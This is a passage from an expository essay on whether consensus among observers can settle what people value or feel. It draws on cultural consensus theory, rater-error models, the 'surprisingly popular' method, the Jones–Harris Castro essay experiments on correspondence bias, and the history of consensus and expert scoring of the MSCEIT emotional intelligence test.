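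The same informants' views on which illnesses need hot remedies and which need cold ones failed the test, although many writers had taken these beliefs to be shared across Latin America. The first two factors were about the same size, and 11 of the 23 people who did this task had negative scores on the first. Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants did not share a coherent set of beliefs on the subject. The method can therefore show that a supposed consensus does not exist.

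Later versions of the theory don't assume a single answer key. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a model that allows several "consensus truths". If two groups of friends read the man with the watch in opposite ways, such a model could identify both readings and who belongs to each group, but it couldn't determine which reading is correct.

Researchers can use the theory to study values in the sense of shared norms. Romney and colleagues cite research on what people consider appropriate ways to discipline children, and a community's consensus is a sensible answer to that question. Whether Ruth puts her marriage first is more like the question about polio. The method could establish what people in her town think of her, but they could still be wrong.

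### Independent errors and shared errors

To treat the consensus as evidence about Ruth herself, someone would have to assume that the answer key is the truth about her and not just the town's opinion. The assumption of independence then becomes much harder to defend. Suppose three interpreters who are each right 90% of the time all say that she puts her marriage first, and that the prior odds are even. If their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are

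0.9³ / 0.1³ = 729 to 1

Now suppose that all three apply the same rule, such as "people who take a job abroad care more about work", and that the rule is right 90% of the time. They will all give the same answer, whether it is right or wrong. The odds that this answer is right are 9 to 1, and they would be the same if a thousand people applied the rule.

The matching formula makes this worse. Three people who apply the same rule give the same answer to every question. The formula therefore gives each of them a competence of 1, which would mean they are never wrong, even though they are wrong one time in ten.

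People are rarely so uniform, but the problem remains when they differ. Suppose a rule is right only 60% of the time, and each interpreter independently departs from it on 10% of the questions. Any two will both follow it on 81% of questions and both depart from it on 1%, so they match 82% of the time. This is the same figure as in the earlier example, so the method again estimates that each is right 90% of the time, when each is actually right 58% of the time. The interpreters would also easily pass the test for a single answer key, because they share one, which is the rule.

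*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) happens to show that a panel can pass this test without its members being independent. One language model played four people from each of 20 countries and answered 310 moral dilemmas as each of them. The usual threshold for a single culture is a first factor three times as large as the second. The median ratio was 23.3, and all 20 panels passed, even though the same model had produced every answer. The check was reasonable for its purpose, which was to make sure the four characters had something in common.

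Even a small risk that interpreters share a rule limits how strongly their agreement supports an answer. Suppose that on one question in ten, without anyone knowing which, all the interpreters use the same rule, which is right 90% of the time, and that on the others they judge independently with the same accuracy. If three interpreters all agree, the odds that they are right are about 68 to 1. The odds fall to about 40 to 1 if ten agree, and to about 9.5 to 1 if fifty agree. Fifty independent people who are each right 90% of the time would all be right on only about one question in 200, so when fifty agree, they most likely used the rule.

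Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, proved a more general result of this kind. Each of their judges is better than chance, but sometimes most of them choose the wrong answer together. A method that assumes independence treats this agreement as overwhelming evidence, and its error rate stays constant however many judges are added. A method that correctly accounts for how the judges' errors are linked can bring its error rate down to zero as the number of judges grows. Shared error can therefore be corrected, but only if its structure is known, and the votes alone may not reveal it. *JABER* (2026), a procedure for checking labelled data, allows for both a correct label and a shared bias as explanations of agreement while it collects further judgements.

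If interpreters share the modules Armstrong describes, their judgments about values would be much closer to the common rule than to independence. Five friends who agree that the man with the watch gave in to an impulse may have noticed different things about him, so their agreement protects against the chance that one of them misheard or misremembered something. But their opinions about what counts as an impulse come from the same modules, so the five count as little more than one.

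Matches also cannot show whether the interpreters are mostly right or mostly wrong, since they determine only the products of competences. Two people with a competence of −0.8 would each be right 10% of the time, yet they would match on 82% of questions, just as two people with a competence of 0.8 would, and almost always on the wrong answer. Romney and colleagues rule out negative competence by assumption. This is reasonable for a culture's beliefs, because most of its members can hardly be wrong about what most of them believe. For values, the assumption ignores the possibility of a community whose members all wrongly think that a hungry man hates food, and the method would give those members high competence scores.

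### Raters with different biases

Seven years earlier, Dawid and Skene (1979) had dealt with a similar problem in medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, they estimated how often individual doctors make errors when nobody knows the patients' "true" responses. Their data, which Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) describe in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, came from five anaesthetists who rated the fitness of 45 patients for surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated every patient three times.

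Romney and colleagues give each informant a single number. Dawid and Skene give each rater a table, whose entry θ_j(k, k′) is the probability that rater j answers k′ when the truth is k. This allows for someone who is good at recognising one thing and bad at recognising another, such as a friend who calls nearly every purchase an impulse. If π_k is the proportion of cases in category k, the probability that a case belongs to k, given the ratings y_j, is proportional to

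π_k · θ_1(k, y_1) · θ_2(k, y_2) · θ_3(k, y_3) · …

Neither the tables nor the true categories are known at the start, so the method begins with a rough guess at the categories. It uses that guess to estimate the tables, then uses the tables to improve the guess, and repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

The result can overrule a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, one case in five belongs to category 1 and the rest to category 2. Two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. The first two often choose category 1 by mistake, on 40% and 30% of the cases that belong to category 2, whereas the third rarely misses a true case of category 1. The two products are

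category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The probability of category 1 is therefore only .11, although it won the vote by two to one.

A model like this could discount the friend who sees impulses everywhere, if the other friends do not share the habit. But it still multiplies the raters' probabilities together, which is valid only if their errors are independent. Passonneau and Carpenter remark that when people measure quality by agreement, "two wrongs make a right", since two annotators who always answer a yes-or-no question wrongly agree perfectly. If too many annotators are like that, Dawid and Skene's model cannot identify the right answers either. The software by Pullin and colleagues starts from a weak assumption that each rater has a 60% chance of being right. Users can change this figure, but they cannot learn from the ratings whether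 the raters are better than chance.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Each of these methods fails when most people share a false belief. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to recover the right answer in some of those cases. They also ask each person to predict how many others will give each answer, and then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

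Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg but expect most people to say yes. Everyone therefore predicts a large vote for "yes". The actual "yes" vote is smaller than predicted, which makes "no" surprisingly popular.

To see why this works, imagine two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people would say yes. As it isn't, 60% do. Suppose people know both figures but not which world they live in. Someone who thinks the worlds equally likely will predict 75%, and everyone who is at all unsure will predict something between 60% and 90%. The average prediction must then be higher than the actual 60%. Prelec and colleagues proved that ideal reasoners choosing between two answers always underestimate the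 vote for the correct one, unless everyone votes for it. They also proved that no method can always identify the correct answer from people's votes and confidence alone, since the same votes and confidence can arise whichever answer is right.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, and 48% fewer on state capitals. On a set of trivia questions the reduction was only 14%, partly because people mostly predicted votes close to an even split, which left little room for surprise. The trivia questions also put the success of Romney and colleagues' general knowledge test in perspective, because they had been chosen so that the majority was wrong as often as it was right in pilot tests.

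In another of their tests, art professionals judged whether twentieth-century works would sell for more than $30,000. Expensive works are rare, so each professional sensibly leaned towards a low price, but a majority vote counts that shared assumption again for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of calling it expensive, while the majority did so only 10% of the time. The new method corrected for this by accepting "expensive" when about a quarter of the professionals voted for it.

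In *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, McCoy and Prelec (2017) contrast their model with cultural consensus models, which look for the consensus answer. Their model looks for the answer that best fits the evidence people hold, even if only a few people hold that evidence. It could help with the man and his watch if some of his friends knew a decisive fact. Suppose two of ten friends have seen the letter about his brother. They say that he was buying a present and expect 85% of the group to call it an impulse. The other eight call it an impulse and expect 95% to agree. On average, the friends predict that 93% will call it an impulse, but only 80% do, so the present is the surprisingly popular answer.

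But suppose there is no letter, and the two dissenters are cynics who think that nobody gives in to temptation and that people buy what they value most. Because they know their view is unusual, they could make the same predictions as the friends who saw the letter, and the method would then endorse them. The proof does not cover this case, because it requires people's votes to reflect evidence that is more likely to turn up if their answer is true, and the cynics would have given the same answer about any man and any watch.

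Prelec and colleagues say that the method can only be as good as its respondents' information. They could check its answers against maps, biopsies and sale prices, but also recommend it for questions whose answers nobody can verify, such as what would have happened under a different policy. Values are a harder case than most of these. Temptation and taste can explain the man's purchases equally well, so if his friends judge him only by what he does, the same proportion will call it temptation whichever explanation is true. If that proportion is 80%, friends who understood the situation perfectly would predict 80%, and neither answer would be surprisingly popular.

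## The Castro essays: observers who agree and are wrong

We can't learn why the man bought the watch by polling his friends, but an experimenter can control why someone acts. Jones and Harris (1967) did this in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, a study of political opinions, which people have to infer from behaviour much as they infer values.

In their first experiment, 51 psychology students at Duke University each read a 200-word essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer on a political science exam. Some essays defended Castro and others attacked him. The exam question either told the writer which side to take or left the choice open. Readers then filled in a ten-item attitude scale as they thought the writer would honestly answer it. Scores could range from 10, strongly against Castro, to 70, strongly for him. The readers' own scores averaged about 32.

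The second experiment had 97 students and presented the essay as the draft of an opening speech for a college debate. The team's adviser had either assigned the debater a side or let him choose. In the third, 121 male students heard a recorded speech about racial segregation by a speaker from New Jersey or Georgia, and scores ran from 15, strongly for segregation, to 105, strongly against. The mean ratings were:

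| Experiment | Chose to argue for | Chose to argue against | Assigned to argue for | Assigned to argue against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Castro, exam | 59.62 | 17.38 | 44.10 | 22.87 |
| 2: Castro, debate | 57.67 | 22.89 | 41.33 | 23.74 |
| 3: segregation, Northern speaker | 37.65 | 90.06 | 59.73 | 89.50 |
| 3: segregation, Southern speaker | 28.88 | 80.80 | 47.87 | 73.15 |

Readers sensibly took an essay at face value when the writer had chosen which side to argue. But even when writers had no choice, readers thought that those who defended Castro liked him much more than those who criticised him did. In both Castro experiments, this gap was about half as large as the gap for writers who had chosen. Psychologists call this the *correspondence bias*, the tendency to infer a disposition from behaviour that the situation is enough to explain.

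### What assignment can check

Suppose a coin toss decides which side each of 200 debaters must argue, and they all comply. The toss has nothing to do with their opinions, so the defenders and the critics will, on average, think much the same of Castro. Accurate readers who rated each debater's opinion of Castro would give both groups about the same average. If the averages are 41 and 24, the readers have made a mistake, and we can know this without asking the debaters what they think. This check can show that readers are wrong no matter how closely they agree, and it does not depend on how they interpret people.

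The gap between the 41 and the 24 cannot be used to correct a reading of any one debater. Some of the defenders may really admire Castro, and a reader who says so about one of those who do is right. The gap also does not show whether the 41, the 24 or both are wrong.

The check also requires that whoever assigns the sides ignores the writers' opinions. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, notes that readers who hear only that someone assigned the position may suspect that the writer's views influenced the assignment. A debate adviser might well give the pro-Castro speech to a sympathiser. Jennings therefore told 246 participants that the author of an essay on the death penalty had been assigned a side at random. On a scale from −4 to 4, they still placed authors who argued for the death penalty at 0.98 and those who argued against it at −0.90.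 Even participants who accepted that the author had no control over the assignment placed the author 0.73 points towards the essay's side.

Jones and Harris supplied the essays, so there was no real writer whose attitude could be compared with the ratings. Reeder, Fletcher and Furman made that comparison in 1989, using essays that other participants had written under instruction. According to Jennings, readers judged the writers' attitudes to be closer to the positions in the essays than the writers themselves reported. The self-reports could also be wrong, but they support the same conclusion as the check by assignment.

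The readers shared a general tendency more than they agreed on specific ratings. In the first experiment, ratings of the writer assigned to defend Castro had a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with 3 or 4 in the other three conditions. Some readers seem to have relied on the essay, and others seem to have almost ignored it. They agreed much more closely about the writer assigned to attack Castro, whose essay expressed what they would have expected an American student to think anyway. That agreement may reflect their shared expectation more than anything they learned about the writer.

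Readers may also have relied on their own opinions in the hard case. In the second experiment, the correlation between a reader's own attitude and the one they attributed to the writer assigned to defend Castro was .93, though only seven readers were in that condition. In the first experiment it was .50 and not statistically significant. This resembles the bias that Ginosar Yaari and colleagues found in people's descriptions of their friends and relatives.

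### Easy explanations that fail

In the second experiment, readers of the assigned pro-Castro essay recognized that the writer had little choice, rating the writer's freedom at 2.08 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Jones and Harris had some readers first write an assigned essay of their own, which gave them experience of arguing for a side under orders, but this had no systematic effect. Readers who had just written an assigned pro-Castro essay rated the writer assigned to defend Castro at 43.75, compared with 38.57 from readers who had not.

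Another possible explanation is that the arguments seemed to be the writer's own. In the third experiment, listeners heard the experimenter give the speaker a list of arguments to draw on. The gap in attributed attitudes between assigned speeches for and against segregation was still about 30 points for the Northerner and 25 for the Southerner.

Observers make the error even when they impose the constraint themselves. In a 1986 experiment by Daniel Gilbert and Edward Jones, observers signalled to another person which of two prepared answers to read aloud. They still judged that person's politics partly by the answers they had picked.

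Readers may feel pressure from the experiment itself, since they are given an essay and asked for a judgement. *The Perceived Value of Constrained Behavior* reports that participants called an assigned essay "not useful" for judging the writer's attitude, then used it for that purpose anyway. In a second experiment, people formed a better impression of someone who attributed a fairly extreme attitude to the writer than of someone who discounted the essay, even when the writer had no choice. If readers expect others to disapprove of caution, they may agree on a confident reading that few of them would defend in private.

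The basic result is easy to repeat. Carleton College has run a version with assigned essays on school vouchers in its classes for more than 20 years, and the difference between the two essays was significant in every comparison the college reports. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a successful replication in 2018 by Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments in many places.

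Researchers have used other tasks to look for related tendencies in language models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) has a model explain a controversial action, once as the person who did it and once as an onlooker. The possible explanations are the same in both cases, and the measured bias is largest when the model attributes its own action to circumstances and someone else's to character. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) asks models to explain successes and failures, and finds that larger models tend to give internal causes while smaller ones rely more on external causes such as luck. These tasks can reveal a preference for one kind of explanation, but they cannot show that an attribution is wrong, because no target has a real attitude to check it against.

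### Whether the readers reasoned badly

The check by assignment also assumes that writers write the essay they are assigned. If some of Castro's fiercest opponents refuse to defend him, those who write the pro-Castro essay will like him slightly more, on average, than everyone who was asked to write it. A reader would then be right to infer from the essay that its writer probably likes Castro slightly more than the average person who was asked.

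Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, build a model on this idea. The probability a that someone writes the essay depends on the strength of the situation, s, and the person's disposition, d:

log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d

With no pressure (s = 0), a person with no leaning either way (d = 0) is equally likely to write for or against Castro. They set s at 2 for an assignment to defend him, so this neutral person complies 88% of the time. A strong supporter (d = 3) complies more than 99% of the time, and a strong opponent (d = −3) only 27% of the time. If a reader thought the supporter and the opponent equally likely to have written an assigned essay, then on finding that it defends Castro, the reader should think the supporter nearly four times as likely.

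In the model, ignoring the essay is close to correct only if more than 98% of people would comply. Morris and Larrick had already made a similar argument in 1995. They repeated the Castro study and also asked readers how likely various people were to write the essay. Walker and colleagues report that readers expected about 85% of writers to comply, and that their attributions were consistent with these estimates.

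The quality of an essay can also be evidence of the writer's views. In a 1971 study, Jones and colleagues found that when someone assigned to support legalising marijuana argued weakly, readers concluded that the writer opposed it, apparently because they expected a neutral writer to do better. In a later study, weak essays led readers to attribute milder views to the writer, but not opposite ones.

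A 1982 experiment by George Quattrone also counts against the idea that people simply neglect situations. He told readers that an essay's author already held the view it expressed, which favoured legalisation, and asked whether the experimental setting had pushed the author towards that view. The readers inferred that it had, although the author's own view was enough to explain the essay. Walker and colleagues' model also predicts this, because neither a person's opinion nor the situation fully determines what they write.

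It is less clear how much of the effect this defence explains. Walker and colleagues claim only to reproduce the pattern of the classic results, and did not fit their model's parameters to the data. In *Inferences about Actions Performed in Constraining Contexts*, Forsyth (2004) measured the relevant beliefs directly. He asked 221 students how common various attitudes to seatbelts were, gave them an essay, and asked how likely people with each attitude were to write it. Bayes' rule, applied to each student's own answers, accounted for about a third of the variation in the attitudes they attributed to the writer. Much of the rest remained unexplained, particularly when the writer had little choice.

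Students who read an assigned essay in favour of seatbelts put the chance that its writer favoured seatbelts at 66.5%, which shows little if any bias, since it was not significantly above the 60% they had estimated for students in general. But students who read an assigned essay against seatbelts had first estimated that 26% of students opposed seatbelts, and they put the chance that the writer did at 54%.

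A rough calculation shows how far refusals could justify that increase. Suppose every opponent of seatbelts would write the essay, which makes it as informative as possible, and 67% of all students would. That was roughly the compliance rate in a 1980 study by Steven Sherman, which Walker and colleagues cite, although the essay there concerned a controversial school policy. The probability that the writer opposes seatbelts is then

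0.26 / 0.67 ≈ 0.39

Refusals would therefore justify at most 13 of the 28 points, and less than one point with 98% compliance. The essay's quality might justify some of the rest, but only if people who liked seatbelts would struggle to write one as good.

The evidence on compliance also conflicts. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, describe compliance as exceptionally high in experiments that ask people to argue against their own views. They add that when Sherman asked students to *predict* whether they would write such an essay, nearly three quarters said they would not. If readers similarly underestimate how readily others comply, they can all reason correctly from the same false assumption and make the same mistake. Jennings thinks this is likely, and that readers' judgements may have good internal consistency but probably have poor external validity. Walker and colleagues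 accept that a model that assumed such an underestimate would only redescribe the bias.

When observers agree because they all rely on the same false estimate, asking more observers does not correct it, as the arithmetic of shared error showed. An experimenter can correct it by asking people to write the essay and counting how many refuse.

### Readers in other cultures

Most of these readers were American students, and people elsewhere may read behaviour differently. Joan Miller (1984) asked adults and children in Chicago and in Mysore, in southern India, to describe and explain good and bad things that people they knew had done. Among adults, general character traits made up about 40% of the Americans' reasons and under 20% of the Indians', while circumstances, including roles and relationships, made up about 18% of the Americans' and 40% of the Indians'. Young children in the two cities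 gave similar explanations, and the difference grew with age. People therefore seem to learn at least some of the assumptions in what Armstrong calls the empathy module.

In one case from Miller's study, a lawyer's motorcycle passenger hit his head in an accident. The lawyer left him at a hospital and went on to court, and the passenger died. Americans tended to say that the lawyer was irresponsible or driven by his career, while Indians were more likely to mention his duty to his client. These explanations attribute different values to the same man. The study shows that the two groups differ, but not whether either is wrong, because nobody had an independent account of what the lawyer cared about.

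The essay experiment can test whether observers are wrong as well as whether groups of observers differ. In 1998, Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett gave the standard version to Koreans and Americans, and both groups inferred the writer's attitude from an assigned essay. When participants first had to write an assigned essay themselves, the Koreans inferred less from the other writer's essay but the Americans did not. The American result matches what Jones and Harris had found thirty years earlier. Jennings lists two more studies that found a difference between East Asians and Americans and one that did not.

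Some of these differences may come from beliefs about the facts. Forsyth notes that Americans in a 2002 study by Miyamoto and Kitayama showed more of the bias than Japanese participants, but also thought the writer was less constrained. If Japanese students are more likely to do such an assignment, each group could be right about writers in its own country. Jennings and Kaiping Peng suggest another explanation, which they call speculative. Two groups could reason in the same way but start from different beliefs about how common the attitude is, and one group would then show a larger gap between its ratings of the two essays.

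An error that both cultures make is harder to detect than one made by only one of them. In the standard version, a researcher who added Korean readers to an American panel would find the same tendency and might take it as confirmation. Where the cultures differ, the researcher at least has a reason to look for a check. If both groups rate the same randomly assigned writers, and nearly all the writers complied, the group with the smaller gap between its average ratings of writers assigned to each side has made less of this error. Without such a check, a vote would only reflect which culture had more readers on the panel.

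The shared error is also a problem for agreement as the *standard* of correctness. Suppose a debater has no strong opinion of Castro, but everyone who reads his assigned speech concludes that he admires Castro. If agreement makes an attribution correct, he does admire Castro, and he would have disliked Castro, with the same thoughts, if the coin toss had assigned him the other side. Counting only well-informed readers doesn't solve this, because these readers already knew that he hadn't chosen his side. If they must also judge correctly how readily people comply with such assignments, Boghossian's objection applies again, since one reader who judged well would be as good an authority as all of them.

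When cultures differ, the defender has to say whose agreement counts. If each culture's reading is correct for that culture, the lawyer's decision counts as putting his career first in Chicago and the same decision counts as doing his duty in Mysore. Curry's view allows this only if the two groups have different models of putting a career first. If they disagree only about how much pressure the lawyer was under, at least one group is wrong about him.

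## An emotion test scored by majority opinion, and why its authors gave that up

The Castro experiments had a check that could show readers were wrong no matter how closely they agreed. Psychologists who write tests of how well people understand others rarely have such a check, but they still need an answer key. John Mayer, Peter Salovey and David Caruso faced this problem when they built a test of *emotional intelligence*, their term for how well people reason about emotions. They first let the majority decide which answers were right.

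The test concerns emotions, but the same question about what makes an answer correct arises for values. Someone who looks at a photograph and says "she is angry" attributes a state to a person based on behaviour, as the friends do when they say that the man with the watch gave in to an impulse. The two kinds of attribution also overlap. Mayer and Salovey say that people typically get angry when something blocks a goal, so an interpreter who sees anger in a face is also assuming that the person wants something.

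### Credit for agreeing

The Mayer–Salovey–Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, or MSCEIT, first appeared in 2000. Its 141 questions include judging how much happiness a photographed face expresses and how well a given response would deal with an emotional situation. In *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence* (2001), Mayer, Salovey and colleagues explain the scoring with an example. If 56% of the sample think a face shows a moderate amount of happiness, anyone who gives that answer earns 0.56, while an answer that 20% of the sample gave would earn 0.20.

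The test also has an expert key, which works the same way but uses the proportion of emotion researchers who chose each answer. The MSCEIT gives marks for agreeing with the sample or the experts, whereas cultural consensus theory treats agreement as a clue to an answer key that nobody has seen.

Scoring by majority opinion can penalise people for noticing something that others miss. Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, give the example of fake smiles, which few people can spot. If 60% of a sample see great happiness in a fake smile and 10% realise that the person is not happy at all, those who were fooled score 0.60 and those who were right score 0.10.

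### The argument that emotional meanings rest on agreement

In 2001 Mayer and colleagues argued that emotion tests should be scored by consensus. Emotional information concerns how people relate to each other, and they thought that "human beings have likely come to a general consensus about many emotional meanings". Fear goes with threat, for example, and happiness with harmonious surroundings. Knowing such meanings is largely a matter of knowing how most people would respond to a situation. They also cited Paul Ekman's cross-cultural research as evidence that facial expressions evolved and that people everywhere can read them.

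They contrasted this with physics, whose laws apply to rocks and stars as well as to people. Many children think that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, and an expert can show that they are wrong. But an expert on emotions studies people, and becomes an expert partly by learning the group's consensus. Experts should therefore give much the same answers as everyone else, with less noise.

The argument is convincing about what emotion words mean. But a shared understanding of anger does not determine whether a particular woman is angry, and the same limit applies to Schwitzgebel's profiles of attitudes.

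Agreement is a more plausible standard for another part of the original test, in which people judged the emotions in landscapes and abstract designs. A photographed woman has feelings that everyone who looks at her could misread, but a landscape has none. If nearly everyone finds a picture of a grey beach sad, it is hard to see what else could make "sad" the right answer.

Mayer and colleagues gave an example in which the majority may be wrong. Billy beats up Bobby, and the test-taker has to say whether Billy was unhappy with himself, felt very good about himself or was afraid. Most people would probably say he was unhappy with himself, but more recent research suggests that bullies tend to have high self-esteem. Mayer and colleagues said that emotion researchers would be less comfortable than physicists about overruling the public, partly because findings in psychology are often contested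 and later reversed. That is a good reason for caution about the answer, but it implies that research could discover the answer. The example also concerns why someone did something, which is what the friends of the man with the watch disagree about.

They also pointed out that ordinary intelligence tests rely on agreement. For the vocabulary and comprehension questions of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test, the developers grouped people's responses and judged how good each kind was. The comparison is fair for vocabulary, since people's use of a word determines its meaning, but it gives less support to a majority's opinion of how someone in a photograph feels.

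Richard Roberts, Moshe Zeidner and Gerald Matthews, who had criticised an earlier version of the test, suspected that it measured conformity. They thought that an artist who finds an original way to express an emotion might be more emotionally intelligent than people who give the usual answers. Mayer and colleagues replied that such an artist still has to know how an audience will react, just as a composer rarely achieves originality by playing off key. This is a good reply when the aim is to move an audience, because success then depends on the audience's reaction. But a friend who wants to know whether a particular person is hurt may do better by ignoring how most people would read the situation.

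### From .26 to .98

Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews had studied the MSCEIT's predecessor, the Multi-Factor Emotional Intelligence Scale, whose expert key came from two of the test's authors. The critics extracted a general factor from people's scores under each key, found that the two factors correlated at only .26, and argued that one of the keys should be dropped.

Mayer and colleagues replied that the scores had matched more closely than the factors. The correlation was .48 overall and between .43 and .78 for three of the test's four parts, but only .02 for perceiving emotions. For the new MSCEIT, they asked 21 emotion researchers to supply the expert key. When they scored more than 2,000 people with both keys, the two sets of scores correlated at .98.

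Both the questions and the experts had changed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from having a larger panel. More experts should help, but averaging their answers doesn't remove any errors they share.

The .98 correlation also comes from applying two scoring keys to the same answers. Suppose the public divides 56%, 30% and 14% among three descriptions of a face, and the experts divide 60%, 28% and 12%. Whichever description someone chooses, they get nearly the same credit under both keys. If the keys are this similar on every question, the scores will correlate almost perfectly, even if neither key matches what the people in the photographs felt. If experts learn their subject partly by studying the consensus, as Mayer and colleagues say, their agreement with it is not an independent check.

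A low correlation would have been more informative, because it would have shown that at least one key was wrong about something. Two keys that match can still both be wrong. The high correlation does answer the complaint that someone's score depends heavily on which key the examiner picks. The critics' reply, *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast* (2001), acknowledged the improvement but still considered the scoring problematic, partly because it neglected group differences in what counts as normal social behaviour.

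Fiori and colleagues suspected that the test's developers had reached .98 by changing the questions until experts and the public agreed, and that this had made the questions worse. They recommended keeping some questions on which the two groups differ, because those questions could reveal expertise. Their suspicion was based on an impression of how the test had developed, and they had no direct evidence of how the developers chose the questions.

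### Whether the ablest people choose the keyed answer

Fiori and colleagues gave the French version of the MSCEIT to 729 people in Belgium. They awarded two points for the experts' most common answer, one for an adjacent answer and none for any other. They then used *item response theory*, which places people's ability and the difficulty of questions on a single scale, to see who was most likely to choose the keyed answers.

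On a good question, the chance of choosing the best answer should keep rising with ability. Fiori and colleagues report that on most of the questions, the people most likely to choose it were not the ones with the greatest ability. The main problem seems to be that the questions were too easy. People of average and high ability gave the same answers, and the test was most precise for people more than one standard deviation below the mean. On 28 of the 30 questions about pictures and 15 of the 20 about faces, the most common response was that the emotion was not present, so people could earn the most credit by mostly reporting that emotions were absent.

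This analysis can reveal weak questions but not a mistake that runs through the whole answer key, because it uses the same key to estimate ability. If the experts misread every fake smile, people who misread them in the same way would be rated the most able. An independent check would have to identify people who are good at reading emotions without relying on the test.

One possible check on the scores is whether high scorers do better in life. In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (2025), Mayer, Caruso and colleagues cite research linking scores on tests of this kind to academic achievement, performance at work and better social relations. These links suggest that the scores measure something useful. But people who share their colleagues' assumptions may get on better with them even if the assumptions are false, so the links don't rule out the critics' suspicion that the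 test measures conformity.

### Smaller groups

A key based on what most people say may also favour the largest group, depending on the kind of consensus scoring, as Barchard and Russell show in *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests* (2006). *Mode scoring* gives 1 for the most common answer and 0 for every other. *Proportion scoring*, which the MSCEIT uses, scores each answer by the proportion of people who chose it. In *Consensus scoring and empirical option weighting of performance-based Emotional Intelligence (EI) tests* (2004), MacCann, Roberts and colleagues compared five ways of scoring by consensus and found these two the most promising.

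Suppose 100 people read about a woman who laughs when a colleague insults her, and choose between "amused" and "hurt". Eighty of them come from a community where 60% choose "amused", and the other 20 come from one where 30% do. That makes 54 people who choose "amused" and 46 who choose "hurt". Under mode scoring, "amused" is therefore the correct answer, so the larger group averages 0.60 and the smaller group 0.30.

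If the sample had instead included 50 people from each community, 55 would have chosen "hurt". The first group's average would then fall to 0.40 and the second's would rise to 0.70, though each community would still read the woman as it did before.

Proportion scoring largely avoids this. In the original sample, "amused" earns 0.54 and "hurt" earns 0.46, so the averages are

larger group: 0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.46 ≈ 0.51

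smaller group: 0.3 × 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.46 ≈ 0.48

Barchard and Russell show that a group can score higher on another group's key than on its own. But proportion scoring fails when people agree within their own group and the groups disagree. If all 80 people from the first community said "amused" and all 20 from the second said "hurt", the first community would average 0.80 and the second 0.20. Barchard and Russell think such splits are unlikely on most ability tests but might occur in assessments of values, beliefs and interests.

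People could split this way over the lawyer in Joan Miller's study, who left his injured passenger at a hospital and went on to court. If 80 Americans all said he put his career first and 20 Indians all said he put his duty first, the Indians would score lower because there were fewer of them. The 20 would score lower even if they were the lawyer's closest friends and knew his reasons.

One remedy is to give each group its own scoring key. Barchard and Russell object that this assumes every group is equally knowledgeable, which is plainly false if one group consists of experts. Two people could also give the same answer about the same lawyer and receive different marks. Using only experts would not solve the problem either, since experts from different groups may disagree just as other people do.

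### What the eight experts did

In 2012, Mayer, Salovey and Caruso, who created the test, still maintained that its scoring stood up to scrutiny in *The validity of the MSCEIT*, a reply to a critic. The 2025 revision, the MSCEIT 2, instead uses *veridical scoring*, which its authors describe as closer to how established intelligence tests work. "Veridical" means truthful, so the name suggests that there is something an answer can be true to.

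The researchers recruited eight psychologists who had published in the field, four at institutions in Europe, two in North America and one each in Asia and Australia. The experts received a manual for each of the test's four areas, 12 to 22 pages long and based on a review of published research. They used these manuals to give each possible answer to 159 questions full credit, no credit or, in some cases, partial credit. The group then discussed any disagreements, with four members meeting in person. After a pilot study with 523 people, the researchers flagged eight questions that seemed unclear, badly worded or wrongly scored, and the panel discarded six of them.

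The manuals are the best reason to think the revised scoring is an independent check. Some questions in the revised test ask which bodily sensations go with an emotion, and research that measures people's bodies could show that the popular answer is wrong. But a manual's independence depends on the research it summarises. A study that filmed people just after they received good or bad news could show that the majority had misread a face, whereas a study that asked volunteers to name the emotion in a photograph would bring majority opinion back into the key.

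Discussion can alert an expert to a reading they had overlooked, which could not happen when each expert filled in the old test alone. But eight people who agree after a discussion have not made eight independent judgements. A confident member may have persuaded the rest, and the final key wouldn't show it.

Removing questions without a clear answer makes sense for a test, because it would be unfair to mark someone down on a question that divides experts. But the panel then agrees on the remaining questions partly because the ones that divided it were removed. People who have to interpret someone's values can't discard the difficult cases. The assistant of the man with the watch, for example, still has to decide whether to hold the payment.

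Later changes relied on statistics. The researchers found some questions about short videos too easy, so they gave no credit for answers the experts had considered partly correct. They also dropped most questions whose scores correlated only weakly with scores on the rest of the test. Such a question may be badly written. But if most of the answer key contained a shared error, a question with the right answer in the key could also correlate weakly, because people who did well on the rest of the test would get it wrong. Finally, the researchers removed seven questions because women and men, or different ethnic groups, answered them differently, which made the test fairer but didn't determine which group was right.

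Overall scores on the old and new tests correlated at .69, after corrections for measurement error and for the narrow range of scores in the sample. The questions and answer formats also changed, so this correlation does not show how much difference the new scoring made.

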